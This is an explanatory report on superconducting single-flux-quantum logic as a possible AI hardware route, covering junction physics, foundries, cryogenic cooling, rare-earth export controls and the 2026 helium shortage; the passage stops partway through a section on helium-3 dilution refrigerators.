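In a superconductor, electrons travel in pairs, and all the pairs move together as a single wave. In a Josephson junction, the barrier is only about a nanometre thick, so the pairs can cross it. The current I depends on φ, which measures how far the wave on one side is ahead of the wave on the other:

I = I_c sin φ

The voltage V depends on how fast φ changes:

V = (Φ₀ / 2π) × dφ/dt

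Below the critical current I_c, φ settles at a fixed value, so current flows without any voltage. Above I_c, no value of φ satisfies the first equation, and φ begins to turn. A resistor beside the junction damps the motion so that it stops after one full turn. Adding up the voltage over that turn gives the fixed size of the junction's pulse:

Φ₀ = h / 2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds

where h is Planck's constant and e the charge of an electron.

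Φ₀ is also the unit of magnetic flux in a superconducting loop, which can hold only whole multiples of it because the wave has to match up with itself after going round. A pulse that enters the loop through one junction leaves one flux quantum inside, along with a current that circulates without a power supply. This represents a one, and an empty loop represents a zero. When a clock pulse reaches a loop holding a one, its current adds to the circulating current and pushes a second junction past I_c. That junction sends a pulse to the next gate, and the loop is empty again. If the loop was already empty, the clock pulse is too weak to push the junction past I_c, and no pulse comes out.

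Engineers call this single flux quantum (SFQ) logic. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026) mentions an 8-bit SFQ microprocessor that can run at 57.2 gigahertz on 11.2 milliwatts. Its clock speed is roughly thirty times that of an H100.

### Why the finest lithography is little help

A loop with inductance L can store a flux quantum only if

L × I_c > Φ₀

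With a critical current of 0.1 milliamperes, the loop's inductance must be at least 21 picohenries. A narrow niobium wire provides roughly half a picohenry per micrometre, so the loop needs about 40 micrometres of wire. Halving the current doubles the required inductance, and therefore the length of wire.

The junctions are also hard to shrink. A junction's critical current is proportional to its area, and in the standard process at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, each square micrometre carries 100 microamperes. A junction for 100 microamperes is therefore about 1.1 micrometres across. If an EUV machine printed it 50 nanometres across, the barrier would have to carry about 500 times as much current per unit of area. To do that, the barrier, which is already only about a nanometre thick, would have to be much thinner.

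The most advanced superconducting process in 2023 had lines 150 nanometres wide, according to Lincoln Laboratory researchers in *Development of Self-Shunted Josephson Junctions For a Ten-Superconductor-Layer Fabrication Process* (2023). Ordinary chipmakers reached that line width around 2000.

Designers are looking for ways to replace the long wires. Lincoln Laboratory offers a film with an inductance of 8 picohenries per square, so a loop needs only a strip less than three times as long as it is wide. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (Razmkhah, Holmes and Pedram, 2026) proposes stacks of extra junctions instead and projects a hundredfold increase in density. These circuits have been simulated but not yet built.

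Most production lines use niobium, which becomes superconducting at about 9 kelvin. A thin coat of aluminium on the niobium oxidises into a good junction barrier, but this barrier degrades above about 200 degrees Celsius, and the glass between the wires needs higher temperatures to fill small gaps well. Niobium-titanium nitride tolerates 400 degrees, the usual limit for the wiring in ordinary chips, and its smaller grains give smoother films. Razmkhah and colleagues caution that nobody has yet proved that junctions made from this nitride can be uniform enough.

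### How far behind a GPU are the circuits?

The largest SFQ circuit has 809,000 junctions, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Superconducting Integrated Circuits*. An H100 has about 99,000 times as many transistors. Razmkhah and colleagues report that a single 32-bit multiplier made in Lincoln Laboratory's standard process would take up 550 square millimetres, or two thirds of the area of an H100, which has thousands of multipliers. The SFQ multiplier would also need about 85 amperes, nearly all of it to keep the junctions ready to switch.

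Imec hopes to close much of the gap with a process for chips with 400 million junctions per square centimetre and a 30-gigahertz clock, which its researchers proposed in *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²* (2023). At that density, a chip the size of an H100 could hold about 3.3 billion junctions, or 4% of the H100's transistor count. Its clock would be about 16 times as fast, so by a crude count it would have about two thirds as many switching events per second. Real performance would be lower, since a superconducting gate usually needs more junctions than an ordinary gate needs transistors.

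Memory is a bigger obstacle. Imec's memory cell uses eight junctions for each bit, according to *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024). Even at 400 million junctions per square centimetre, that is only

400 million / 8 = 50 million bits ≈ 6 megabytes

per square centimetre. A language model with 8 billion weights of one byte each would fill nearly two 300-millimetre wafers with memory alone. A single stack of high-bandwidth memory can hold three times as much.

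Other superconducting memories are at an earlier stage. *Scalable Superconducting Nanowire Memory Array with Row-Column Addressing* (2025) describes a 16-bit array that works at 1.3 kelvin. Its lowest error rate is one in 100,000 operations, and reading a bit erases it. Each read uses 0.2 picojoules, about a million times the energy of switching one junction.

Many designers want to put ordinary semiconductor memory in the refrigerator beside the superconducting logic, but semiconductor circuits need signals of around 1 volt. A stack of 16 junctions can raise a pulse to about 45 millivolts, and a semiconductor amplifier has to raise it the rest of the way. These stacks work at no more than a few gigahertz, and one team has demonstrated such a memory at 1 gigahertz and 4 kelvin. A processor running at 57 gigahertz would spend much of its time waiting for data. Its builder would also depend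 on the same memory manufacturers as everyone else.

### Who has a production line?

| Line | Owner or public backer | Wafer | Superconducting layers | Largest digital circuit | Outside orders | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Massachusetts | US Defense Department; MIT runs it | 200 mm | 8, plus one for inductors | 809,000 junctions | Research teams | Research foundry |
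| SEEQC, New York | Private; takes part in US and British quantum programmes | 150 mm | 4 to 8 | Not published | Yes | Commercial, in small volumes |
| SkyWater, Minnesota | IonQ; Pentagon-accredited | 200 mm | 6 as standard | Not published | Yes | Developing an SFQ process |
| Imec, Belgium | Non-profit with Flemish government funding | 300 mm | Not published | None yet; target of 400 million junctions per cm² | Partners | Developing test chips |
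| AIST, Japan | Japanese government | Up to 100 mm | Up to 9 | Over 20,000 junctions | Mainly research partners | Research |
| VTT, Finland | Finnish state | 150 mm | 2 | Simple circuits only | Yes | Shared research wafers |
| SIMIT, Shanghai | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 100 mm | 7 in its newest process | Small test circuits in that process | Mainly research partners | Research |

Europe also has FLUXONICS, a network whose foundry is at a public institute in Jena, Germany. Mustafa and Köse count its process among the established ones, along with those of Lincoln Laboratory, SEEQC, AIST and SIMIT. VTT's process is too simple for a processor, but universities can easily buy junctions made with it. CMC's *VTT Niobium SWAPS Junction Process* describes how the Canadian non-profit sells places on shared wafers and delivers 20 copies of each design.

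SEEQC is the easiest place to order a complex digital circuit. It took over the factory of Hypres, a company founded in 1983, and the site has made more than 5,000 designs. SEEQC's *Foundry Services* advertises a turnaround of six weeks for a chip with four niobium layers and eight weeks for one with six layers. In mid-2026 SEEQC filed to list its shares on Nasdaq while pursuing a merger that valued it at about $1 billion, according to Quantum Computing Report.

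SkyWater has the most production experience. It makes D-Wave's quantum processors, which contain about a million junctions but are not general-purpose digital logic. In November 2025 it agreed to develop SFQ chips with QuamCore, an Israeli quantum computing company. The Quantum Insider's *SkyWater Technology And QuamCore Announce Collaboration to Fabricate Digital Superconducting Controller* (2025) gives a schedule of 12 to 18 months for test chips, so the first are due between late 2026 and spring 2027.

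Imec's process is the one companies hope to use for AI. Two of its former researchers, Anna and Quentin Herr, helped found the start-up Snowcap Compute. They had earlier worked on superconducting computers at the American defence company Northrop Grumman. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that Snowcap projects 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, even after counting the power for cooling. Imec has projected a gain in energy efficiency of up to 200 times. Snowcap planned its first basic chip for the end of 2026 and full systems later.

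On 1 December 2026 a second start-up, Great Sky, announced that it would design test chips with Imec, which has also invested in it. Great Sky's circuits are analogue neural networks that communicate by single photons. They are not digital logic, but they depend on the same manufacturing process. Imec is also working on that process with "foundries, hyperscalers and system companies", according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*. Hyperscalers operate the largest data centres.

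### Does it matter that IonQ bought SkyWater?

IonQ, an American quantum computing company, completed its purchase of SkyWater on 31 July 2026. *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry* (Godoy, 2026) gives the price as $1.8 billion. IonQ builds its computers from trapped ions and has little need for Josephson junctions, but some of its rivals need them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, therefore had to consider whether IonQ could cut off those rivals' supply or learn their secrets. The FTC's leaders disagreed over whether to impose conditions, but imposed none.

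Commissioner Mark R. Meador did not regard SkyWater as a bottleneck (*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, 2026). SkyWater had only eight quantum customers at the end of 2025, he wrote, and quantum companies could use other foundries or build their own. He expected any harm to be brief. In May the Commerce Department had announced about $2 billion for nine quantum companies, including money for foundries at IBM and GlobalFoundries.

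His reasoning is less reassuring for superconducting logic because he considered every kind of quantum computer, including those that use ions or light. A foundry for ion traps doesn't help someone who needs a chip with six layers of niobium. An American company that needs a complex SFQ chip can use SEEQC, perhaps soon SkyWater, and Lincoln Laboratory if the company has a place in a research programme.

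SkyWater says it will keep serving outside customers. In September it signed a multi-year contract with Qolab, another quantum computing company, which will be a lead customer for its new superconducting process (The Quantum Insider's *SkyWater and Qolab Partner on Superconducting Quantum Device Manufacturing*). This is some evidence that IonQ is keeping the foundry open to other companies, although Qolab wants wiring, filters and amplifiers rather than digital logic.

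### A chokepoint, or just a small market?

Superconducting logic meets the first condition for a chokepoint because nobody can build a superconducting computer without a fabrication line that makes Josephson junctions. Supply is also concentrated. The US government has authority over three of the most capable lines and could bar them from working for foreign customers.

But there is little trade in these chips to forbid. SEEQC's 5,000 designs average a little over a hundred a year since Hypres was founded. Most of the new money comes from quantum computing companies, which want SFQ chips to control their qubits. *Fabrication Process and Properties of Fully-Planarized Deep-Submicron Nb/Al-AlOx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2014), from Lincoln Laboratory, reported that the density of junction circuits had hardly grown in 25 years and attributed this partly to low funding. Companies had little reason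 to build a second or third line when the existing ones were not full.

New production lines have not taken very long to build once funded. Lincoln Laboratory started with about a decade of experience making superconducting qubits and had funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It used 200-millimetre production equipment typical of foundries. By 2019, after six years of developing a series of processes, it had reached nine superconducting layers with 350-nanometre features, according to *Planarized Fabrication Process With Two Layers of SIS Josephson Junctions* (2019).

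SIMIT moved at a similar pace. *Development of Multi-Layer Fabrication Process for SFQ Large Scale Integrated Digital Circuits* (2020) describes a SIMIT process with three niobium layers and 10 lithography masks. *Development of 15kA/cm² Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one with seven niobium layers and 19 masks. The newer process's junctions were designed to carry two and a half times as much current per unit of area, so they could be smaller. SIMIT has not yet shown that it can make circuits as large as Lincoln Laboratory's. But if the United States refused to make superconducting chips for Chinese designers, the main effect would be that they had their chips made in Shanghai instead.

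Existing producers can also help others start manufacturing. In December 2025, SEEQC (2025) announced that it would build a second SFQ line with ITRI, a research institute backed by Taiwan's government. The first phase is to transfer SEEQC's process and adapt it to the new line. Any attempt at control would then involve Taiwan's government too.

### Could an ordinary foundry do it?

Imec's process could allow many more companies to make these chips. It uses 300-millimetre wafers, standard insulating materials and 28-nanometre-generation lithography, which does not require EUV. TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries, Samsung and China's SMIC all have 28-nanometre lines. A foundry would have to add equipment for depositing niobium-titanium nitride and keep this material away from its ordinary transistors, but it could use most of its existing machines. American controls on chipmaking equipment would not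 cover a Chinese 28-nanometre line.

Owning the machines is not enough to get working chips. Imec reports that the width of its junctions varies by less than 2% (one standard deviation) across a wafer. Critical current depends on area, so a 2% error in width changes it by about 4%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the worst of 400 million junctions will be about six standard deviations from the average, and its critical current will be wrong by

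6 × 4% = 24%

SFQ gates typically tolerate errors of 20 to 30%, but current falls exponentially as the barrier gets thicker, so a difference of a single layer of atoms matters. Imec and its partners will have learned to control the thickness before anyone else, and a foundry would probably need their help for some years. The Belgian government could then restrict the transfer of that knowledge more easily than any government could restrict the machines. Its control would still be weak, because a few people can take much of the knowledge with them, as the Herrs did when they moved from Northrop Grumman to Imec and then to Snowcap.

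### Is niobium scarce?

Brazil mines about 90% of the world's niobium and Canada most of the rest, so the Herfindahl index by country is more than 8,000. Snowcap's chief executive, Michael Lafferty, has said that the company depends on those two countries for its material.

The quantities are trivial, however. Niobium has a density of 8.57 grams per cubic centimetre, so eight layers, each 0.2 micrometres thick, over a whole 200-millimetre wafer weigh

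m = π × 10² × 0.00016 × 8.57 ≈ 0.43 grams

A million wafers would carry 430 kilograms of niobium. A factory that wasted nine tenths of the metal would need about 4 tonnes to make them. The world produces roughly 100,000 tonnes a year, mostly to strengthen steel. Chipmakers need a much purer grade than steelmakers do, but companies in the United States, Germany, Japan and China can refine niobium to that purity.

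## What does cooling a computer to 4 kelvin require, and who supplies it?

Removing one watt of heat at 4 kelvin takes at least 70 watts of electricity, and real refrigerators need between about 230 and 6,000. The efficient ones are large helium plants. Two European groups build them, and a Chinese company has begun to. Most small coolers come from Japan and the United States, and they contain rare earths, whose supply China dominates. Both types run on helium, which became scarce in 2026 after war cut off exports from Qatar. But a closed-cycle refrigerator loses so little helium that a shortage would hurt ordinary chip factories long before it stopped a running superconducting computer.

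### Why one watt costs at least seventy

A refrigerator takes heat Q from something cold, at temperature T_c, and uses work W to push it out into a warm room, at temperature T_h. The room receives both the heat and the work. Heat carries entropy (roughly, disorder) equal to its amount divided by the temperature, and total entropy cannot fall. So

(Q + W) / T_h ≥ Q / T_c

which rearranges to

W ≥ Q × (T_h − T_c) / T_c

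For one watt at 4.2 kelvin, the boiling point of helium, and a room at 300 kelvin, the minimum is

1 × (300 − 4.2) / 4.2 ≈ 70 watts

At 77 kelvin, where nitrogen boils, the same formula gives only 2.9 watts.

Real machines fall well short of this ideal. A common small cryocooler from Sumitomo Heavy Industries removes 1.5 watts of heat at 4.2 kelvin and draws about 7 kilowatts of electricity. The large helium plants at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, each remove 18 kilowatts of heat at 4.5 kelvin and draw about 4.2 megawatts.

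| | Small cooler | LHC helium plant |
|---|---|---|
| Heat removed | 1.5 W | 18,000 W |
| Electricity | about 7 kW | about 4,200 kW |
| Electricity per watt removed | about 4,700 W | about 230 W |
| Share of ideal efficiency | 1.5% | 28% |
| Needed for a computer that gives off 1 kW | 667 coolers | 6% of one plant |
| Electricity for that computer's cooling | 4.7 MW | 0.23 MW |

A plant built just for a 1-kilowatt computer would be less efficient than the LHC's and might draw 350 to 400 kilowatts, which is still less than a tenth of what 667 small coolers would use.

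Whether superconducting logic saves energy depends on the refrigerator. At 230 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed, its roughly thousandfold energy saving per switching event shrinks to about fourfold. With small coolers, the superconducting circuit uses nearly five times as much energy as an ordinary one. To achieve the 25-fold gain that Snowcap projects after cooling, the circuits themselves would have to use nearly 6,000 times less energy than ordinary ones, even with a refrigeration plant as efficient as the LHC's.

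Wiring adds heat of its own. A thick copper wire conducts heat down from the room, while a thin one warms up because of its resistance. With the best compromise, a metal wire carrying a current I delivers

Q = I × √(L × (T_h² − T_c²))

to the cold end, where L is about 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ for most metals. From 300 to 4.2 kelvin, this comes to 47 milliwatts per ampere. The 32-bit superconducting multiplier that Razmkhah and colleagues describe needs about 85 amperes, so its two supply wires would bring in 8 watts, enough to occupy more than five small coolers. Designers can stop most of this heat at an intermediate stage near 50 kelvin, where removing it is much cheaper, and run superconducting wire from there. They can also pass the same current through several parts of the circuit in turn.

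### How the two kinds of refrigerator work

Most small coolers are Gifford–McMahon (GM) coolers or pulse tubes. In both, a compressor at room temperature pushes helium through a regenerator, a tube packed with tiny cold beads that cool the gas on its way in. The gas then expands at the far end, which cools it further, and absorbs heat from the chip. On its way out, it cools the beads again for the next cycle, about a second later. These coolers are far less efficient than an ideal cooler because the gas does little useful work as it expands and friction in the beads wastes more energy. But they are compact, and one person can install them.

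A large plant keeps the helium flowing in one direction. Returning cold gas cools the compressed helium in heat exchangers, and the helium then spins a series of turbines, which cool it further by taking energy out of it. A final valve turns part of the gas into liquid, which boils as it cools the computer. The exchangers and turbines waste much less energy than a regenerator, but they are worth building only on a large scale.

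The plant is also easier to maintain. The seals in a GM cooler need replacing after roughly 10,000 hours, so a computer with 667 coolers would need between one and two services a day. Pulse tubes have no moving parts at the cold end and need less maintenance, but they usually draw more power. A typical one uses about 12 kilowatts to remove 2 watts of heat.

### Who builds them?

| Supplier | Where it builds them | Product |
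|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Heavy Industries | Japan | GM coolers and pulse tubes, mostly 1–2 W |
| Cryomech, owned by Bluefors of Finland | New York State | Pulse tubes, mostly 1–2 W |
| Pride | Nanjing, China | GM coolers of similar size |
| Linde | Switzerland | Helium plants, from about 100 W to tens of kilowatts |
| Air Liquide | France | Helium plants of similar size |
| Fullcryo | China | Helium plants, so far smaller than the LHC's |

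No reliable market shares exist for either type. Sumitomo is probably the largest maker of small coolers, because many hospital MRI scanners use one to keep their superconducting magnets cold. Hospitals buy roughly 5,000 scanners a year, so an order for 667 coolers would be noticeable but not impossible to fill. Bluefors, better known for the colder refrigerators used in quantum computing, bought Cryomech in 2023.

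Large plants have fewer suppliers. The LHC's eight plants came from Linde and Air Liquide or companies they absorbed, and few other Western companies have built anything comparable. PsiQuantum, whose quantum computer also has to run at a few kelvin, chose Linde in 2025 to build the plant for its planned site in Brisbane. Buyers typically wait two or three years for such a plant. If France and Switzerland both refused to supply a customer, it would have trouble finding another Western source.

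China would be the hardest customer to cut off because it can build its own refrigeration plants. In 2021 the Technical Institute of Physics and Chemistry, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, completed one that removes 2.5 kilowatts of heat at 4.5 kelvin, which could cool two 1-kilowatt computers with some capacity to spare. The company Fullcryo grew out of that institute. A Chinese plant may use more electricity and need more repairs than a European one, but a European embargo would delay a Chinese superconducting computer rather than prevent it.

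### What are the rare earths for?

The beads in a small cooler have to store heat, which gets difficult near 4 kelvin. In an ordinary solid at low temperature, the heat needed to warm it by one degree is proportional to the cube of the temperature:

C ∝ T³

This heat capacity falls by a factor of 4³ = 64 between 20 and 5 kelvin, so early coolers, which used lead beads, could not reach 4 kelvin.

Magnetic materials can avoid the problem. Each atom acts as a small magnet. These magnets point in random directions when the material is warm and line up below a certain temperature. Making them random again absorbs heat, so the heat capacity peaks around that temperature. Some rare-earth compounds have this peak at a useful temperature, near 5 kelvin for gadolinium oxysulfide and a little higher for holmium-copper and erbium-nickel. *No Need for Rare Earths or Liquid Helium!* (2025), from Japan's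 National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS), dates holmium-copper coolers to the 1990s and describes a dramatic improvement over lead.

The quantities are small. Take a bed of holmium-copper beads 3.5 centimetres across and 8 centimetres long, with beads filling 63% of the space. The compound weighs about 9 grams per cubic centimetre and is 56.5% holmium, so the bed contains

m = π × 1.75² × 8 × 0.63 × 9 × 0.565 ≈ 250 grams

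of holmium. The world produces about 100 tonnes of holmium a year, according to NIMS. A computer with 667 small coolers would need about 170 kilograms, or 0.17% of that. Gadolinium is cheap as well. Johnston, in *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey summary, gives an average price of $30 per kilogram for gadolinium oxide in 2025.

China's controls treat the metals differently:

| Metal | Chinese rule | Status in early December 2026 |
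|---|---|---|
| Gadolinium | Announcement No. 18, April 2025 | In force; exporters need a licence |
| Holmium, erbium | Announcement No. 57, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

*Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), covers gadolinium metal, its oxide and compounds that contain it, so it should include gadolinium oxysulfide. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第57号* (2025) lists holmium-copper alloy in forms that include granules and powder, and holmium materials for magnetic refrigeration. It doesn't list erbium-nickel, but a customs officer could treat that as one of the erbium compounds it does cover.

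The holmium and erbium rule has never taken effect because China suspended it the day before it was due to start on 8 November 2025, according to Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*. The suspension was to end on 10 November 2026, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the ministry extended it by two months during trade talks with Washington. Another suspended rule from October 2025 would have required a Chinese licence even for foreign-made parts that contain Chinese rare earths, according to IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* (2026). If China lifted both suspensions, Sumitomo might need Beijing's permission to sell a Japanese-made cooler to an American customer.

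The April 2025 rule looks more permanent, and Sanderson (2026), in *China and rare earths supply chain*, expects it to stay. Sanderson also reports that Chinese exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell in 2025, especially to Japan and the United States. British companies mostly suffered delays rather than a complete cut-off. Johnston notes that China has also issued general licences to some exporters, which let them ship repeatedly without applying each time.

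On 24 February 2026, China's commerce ministry put Sumitomo Heavy Industries on a watch list of 20 Japanese organisations whose use of dual-use goods it said it could not verify (translated in Geopolitechs, *China sanctions 50 Japanese companies*, 2026). Exporters cannot use a general licence to supply a listed company. They must apply for an individual licence, with a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods won't strengthen Japan's military (Jiang and Xiong, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*, 2026). The ministry has no deadline for deciding. A company can apply to leave the list once it has cooperated with checks.

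For now, the listing mainly affects gadolinium that Sumitomo buys directly from China, since holmium needs no licence while the rule is suspended. The beads for 1,000 coolers would contain 250 kilograms of holmium, so the company could store years of supply on a few shelves. Coolers need new beads only if the old ones wear out. Japanese companies also know how to make the beads. Santoku's patent *HoCu-based cold-storage material, and cold-storage device and refrigerating machine each equipped therewith* covers versions of holmium-copper in which aluminium or another metal replaces some of the copper.

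A substitute without rare earths already works in the laboratory. Terada, Mamiya and colleagues made beads from an oxide of copper, iron and a little aluminium, in which the magnetic atoms sit in triangles. Each atom's magnetic moment tends to point the opposite way to its neighbours', but in a triangle the third moment cannot oppose both of the others. The moments therefore stay disordered down to very low temperatures, so the material can still absorb heat there. In a GM cooler, the beads performed about as well as holmium compounds. A manufacturer would still have to show that they survive years of vibration.

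Large helium plants don't need rare-earth magnetic beads because they use heat exchangers instead. China's rare-earth controls could therefore delay prototypes and small machines, but they have little effect on these plants, which are the only refrigerators that make a large superconducting computer worthwhile.

### Where does helium come from?

Both kinds of refrigerator need helium, the only substance that stays fluid at 4 kelvin under ordinary pressure. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, lists no substitute below about 17 kelvin. Producers separate helium from natural gas and rarely drill for it alone, so output depends mostly on the natural gas market. NIMS (2025) warns that a shift to renewable energy could eventually shrink the supply.

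Goodin estimates production in 2025 as follows:

| Country | Million cubic metres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 44% |
| Qatar | 63 | 34% |
| Russia | 18 | 10% |
| Algeria | 11 | 6% |
| Canada | 6 | 3% |
| China | 3 | 2% |
| Poland | 3 | 2% |

The American figure includes some helium sent from Canada for purification. The Herfindahl index by country is about 3,200, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market but far below gallium's 9,800. World helium output is about 32,000 tonnes.

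Helium is hard to store, so buyers run short within weeks or months when a big producer stops supplying it. Exporters ship it as a liquid in insulated containers that hold about 41,000 litres. Heat slowly leaks in, and after roughly six weeks the pressure gets so high that the container has to release gas. Large reserves are practical only underground. The United States once kept one in Texas, but Congress ordered the government to privatise it, and the industrial gas company Messer completed the purchase in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

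### The shortage of 2026

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, attacks damaged Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest helium production base. QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied natural gas (LNG), which shut its three helium plants and removed about 30% of world supply, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, so any helium Qatar could still produce had no easy way to reach customers.

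Other governments then restricted their own helium exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April, which mainly affected buyers in Asia, including China, because the United States and the European Union had already banned imports of Russian helium. On 10 July China banned its own exports with immediate effect (Xinhua's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (2026)). A commerce ministry spokesman said that China, a major importer, wanted to secure its domestic supply, and that the ministry would adjust the ban as supply and demand changed (Xinhua's *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes* (2026)).

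China's ban on helium exports would have removed less than 2% of world supply even if China had been exporting everything it produced. China depends on foreign helium, and the ban gives it little power to coerce anyone, unlike its controls on gallium or indium phosphide.

Taiwan was the most exposed of the major buyers. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Rare gases are a customs category that includes helium. Chipmakers blow helium behind wafers to carry away heat during production, and much of it escapes afterwards, so TSMC's factories need constant deliveries.

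By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Buyers can evidently switch countries within a few months, but American producers could not replace all the missing gas. The United States exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025, compared with Qatar's total production of 63 million, and most of the American exports already had customers.

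The shortage continued into the autumn. In June a source said QatarEnergy was ready to restart LNG production and could reach its remaining capacity within a month (Zawya, *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*). But in late September the company told Asian and European customers that LNG shipments would stay suspended into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). Russian and Chinese restrictions were still limiting helium supply in late October (Euronews, *US designates helium as critical material as Europe faces supply squeeze*, 2026).

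On 23 October the US Energy Department designated helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers and brings closer government monitoring. St. John quotes Audrey Robertson, the assistant secretary responsible, calling helium a potential "single point of failure" for industries including semiconductors and quantum computing. The Geological Survey put helium on its own list of critical minerals in 2018 but later removed it because domestic supply seemed secure.

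Despite the shortage, no chip factory is known to have closed. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, was rationing deliveries. Early in the crisis, SK hynix had said that it had enough stock and several sources, and saw almost no chance of disruption. Some other users probably bore more of the shortage, since chipmakers can afford high helium prices more easily than university laboratories or balloon sellers can.

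On 5 December Qatar's energy minister said that the damaged LNG production lines at Ras Laffan would restart by mid-2029, which is ahead of schedule (Cabral (2026), *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*). Qatar's helium plants take their gas from LNG production, so their output will probably stay below the 2025 level until then, even if ships can pass freely through Hormuz. New sources are small by comparison. Oman LNG plans a plant that would produce 1,000 tonnes of helium a year (MEED (2026), *Oman LNG announces helium project*), about a tenth of what Qatar produced in 2025.

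The United States now has more power over the helium supply than any other country, because it produces the most and supplies East Asian chipmakers. But broad export restrictions would first hurt the Taiwanese and South Korean factories that make processors and memory for American AI companies. The United States could still withhold helium only from China, as long as its allies did not resell it there. China would then rely more on Russia, which sends gas east and has its own reasons to keep Chinese industry running.

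### How much does a running machine lose?

A superconducting computer that let its helium boil away would be ruinously expensive. Boiling one gram of liquid helium absorbs about 20.7 joules, so a computer that gives off 1 kilowatt would boil off

1,000 / 20.7 ≈ 48 grams per second

or about 1,500 tonnes a year. That is nearly 5% of world production. At the 2025 base price of $12 per cubic metre, it would cost about $108 million.

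A closed plant captures the gas, compresses it and cools it again. Suppose a plant for this computer holds 2,000 litres of liquid, at 0.125 kilograms per litre, and another 50 kilograms of gas in its pipes and tanks. Its inventory is

2,000 × 0.125 + 50 = 300 kilograms

which would have cost about $21,000 in 2025. If 10% escapes each year through worn seals and during repairs, the operator has to replace 30 kilograms, worth about $2,100. Some twenty ordinary gas cylinders would hold a year's supply. An operator with a hundred cylinders in a shed could run for five years without a delivery.

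Small coolers use even less. A typical one contains about 25 litres of gas at 16 times atmospheric pressure, which is 0.4 cubic metres at normal pressure and costs about $5. All 667 coolers together would hold about 270 cubic metres. The manufacturer fills and seals them, and the owner adds gas only after a leak or a repair.

A shortage would hurt new machines more than existing ones, because a new machine needs its first fill all at once. Helium distributors usually ration each customer to a share of its past purchases, and a new customer has none. Linde and Air Liquide are also among the largest helium distributors, so the company that builds a plant can often supply its first fill.

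For a large build-out, refrigeration plants would be much harder to get than helium. Computers that gave off a total of 1 megawatt of heat at 4 kelvin would need the equivalent of about 56 LHC refrigeration plants and at least 230 megawatts of electricity. At 300 kilograms of helium per kilowatt, the first fill would take 300 tonnes, just under 1% of a year's world production.

The LHC holds much more helium relative to its cooling capacity, because the helium fills 27 kilometres of magnets. It has about 130 tonnes, or 16 tonnes for each of its eight plants. At the same 10% loss rate, each plant would need 1.6 tonnes a year, worth about $115,000 at the 2025 price. Accidents can add to these losses. In September 2008 an electrical fault damaged the LHC's magnets and released about 6 tonnes of helium in a single day. Liquid helium expands about 700-fold when it becomes a warm gas, so a computer's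 operator would need large tanks to catch it all after a serious failure. Without them, the computer could lose more helium in a day than it would through several years of leaks.

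## Does helium-3 matter for AI computing?

Helium-3 matters for AI only if quantum computers are used for AI. Superconducting digital chips at 4 kelvin, photonic processors and neuromorphic chips don't need it. Quantum computers with superconducting qubits need it because they work at about a hundredth of a kelvin, and their refrigerators run on a mixture of helium-3 and ordinary helium-4. The world produces only about 40,000 litres of helium-3 gas a year. Nearly all of it comes from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments make for nuclear weapons and that also builds up in some power reactors.

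### Why qubits have to be so cold

An ordinary bit is either one or zero, while a qubit can be in a combination of both. In a superconducting qubit, the two states are energy levels of a small circuit with a Josephson junction in it. A microwave pulse of frequency f can lift the qubit from the lower level to the upper one, and so can stray heat. At temperature T, the chance of finding an undisturbed qubit in the upper level, divided by the chance of finding it in the lower one, is

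r = exp(−hf / kT)

where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A typical qubit works at 5 gigahertz, which makes hf/k equal to 0.24 kelvin.

| Temperature | r |
|---|---|
| 4 K | 0.94 |
| 0.1 K | 0.09 |
| 0.02 K | 0.000006 |

At 4 kelvin, heat would put the qubit in its upper energy level almost as often as its lower one. Superconducting digital logic tolerates that temperature because each switching event involves about 3,600 times the thermal energy, kT.

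### How a dilution refrigerator works

A liquid cools as it evaporates, because the atoms that leave take heat with them. Near absolute zero, hardly any atoms have enough energy to leave. A dilution refrigerator can still cool at these temperatures because its helium-3 passes into liquid helium-4 instead of into empty space.

Below about 0.87 kelvin, a mixture of helium-3 and helium-4 separates into two layers, with nearly pure helium-3 floating on helium-4 that has some helium-3 dissolved in it. Helium-3 absorbs heat when it moves from the upper layer to the lower one. The lower layer can hold about 6.6% helium-3 even at absolute zero, so this cooling keeps working at temperatures where evaporation has stopped.

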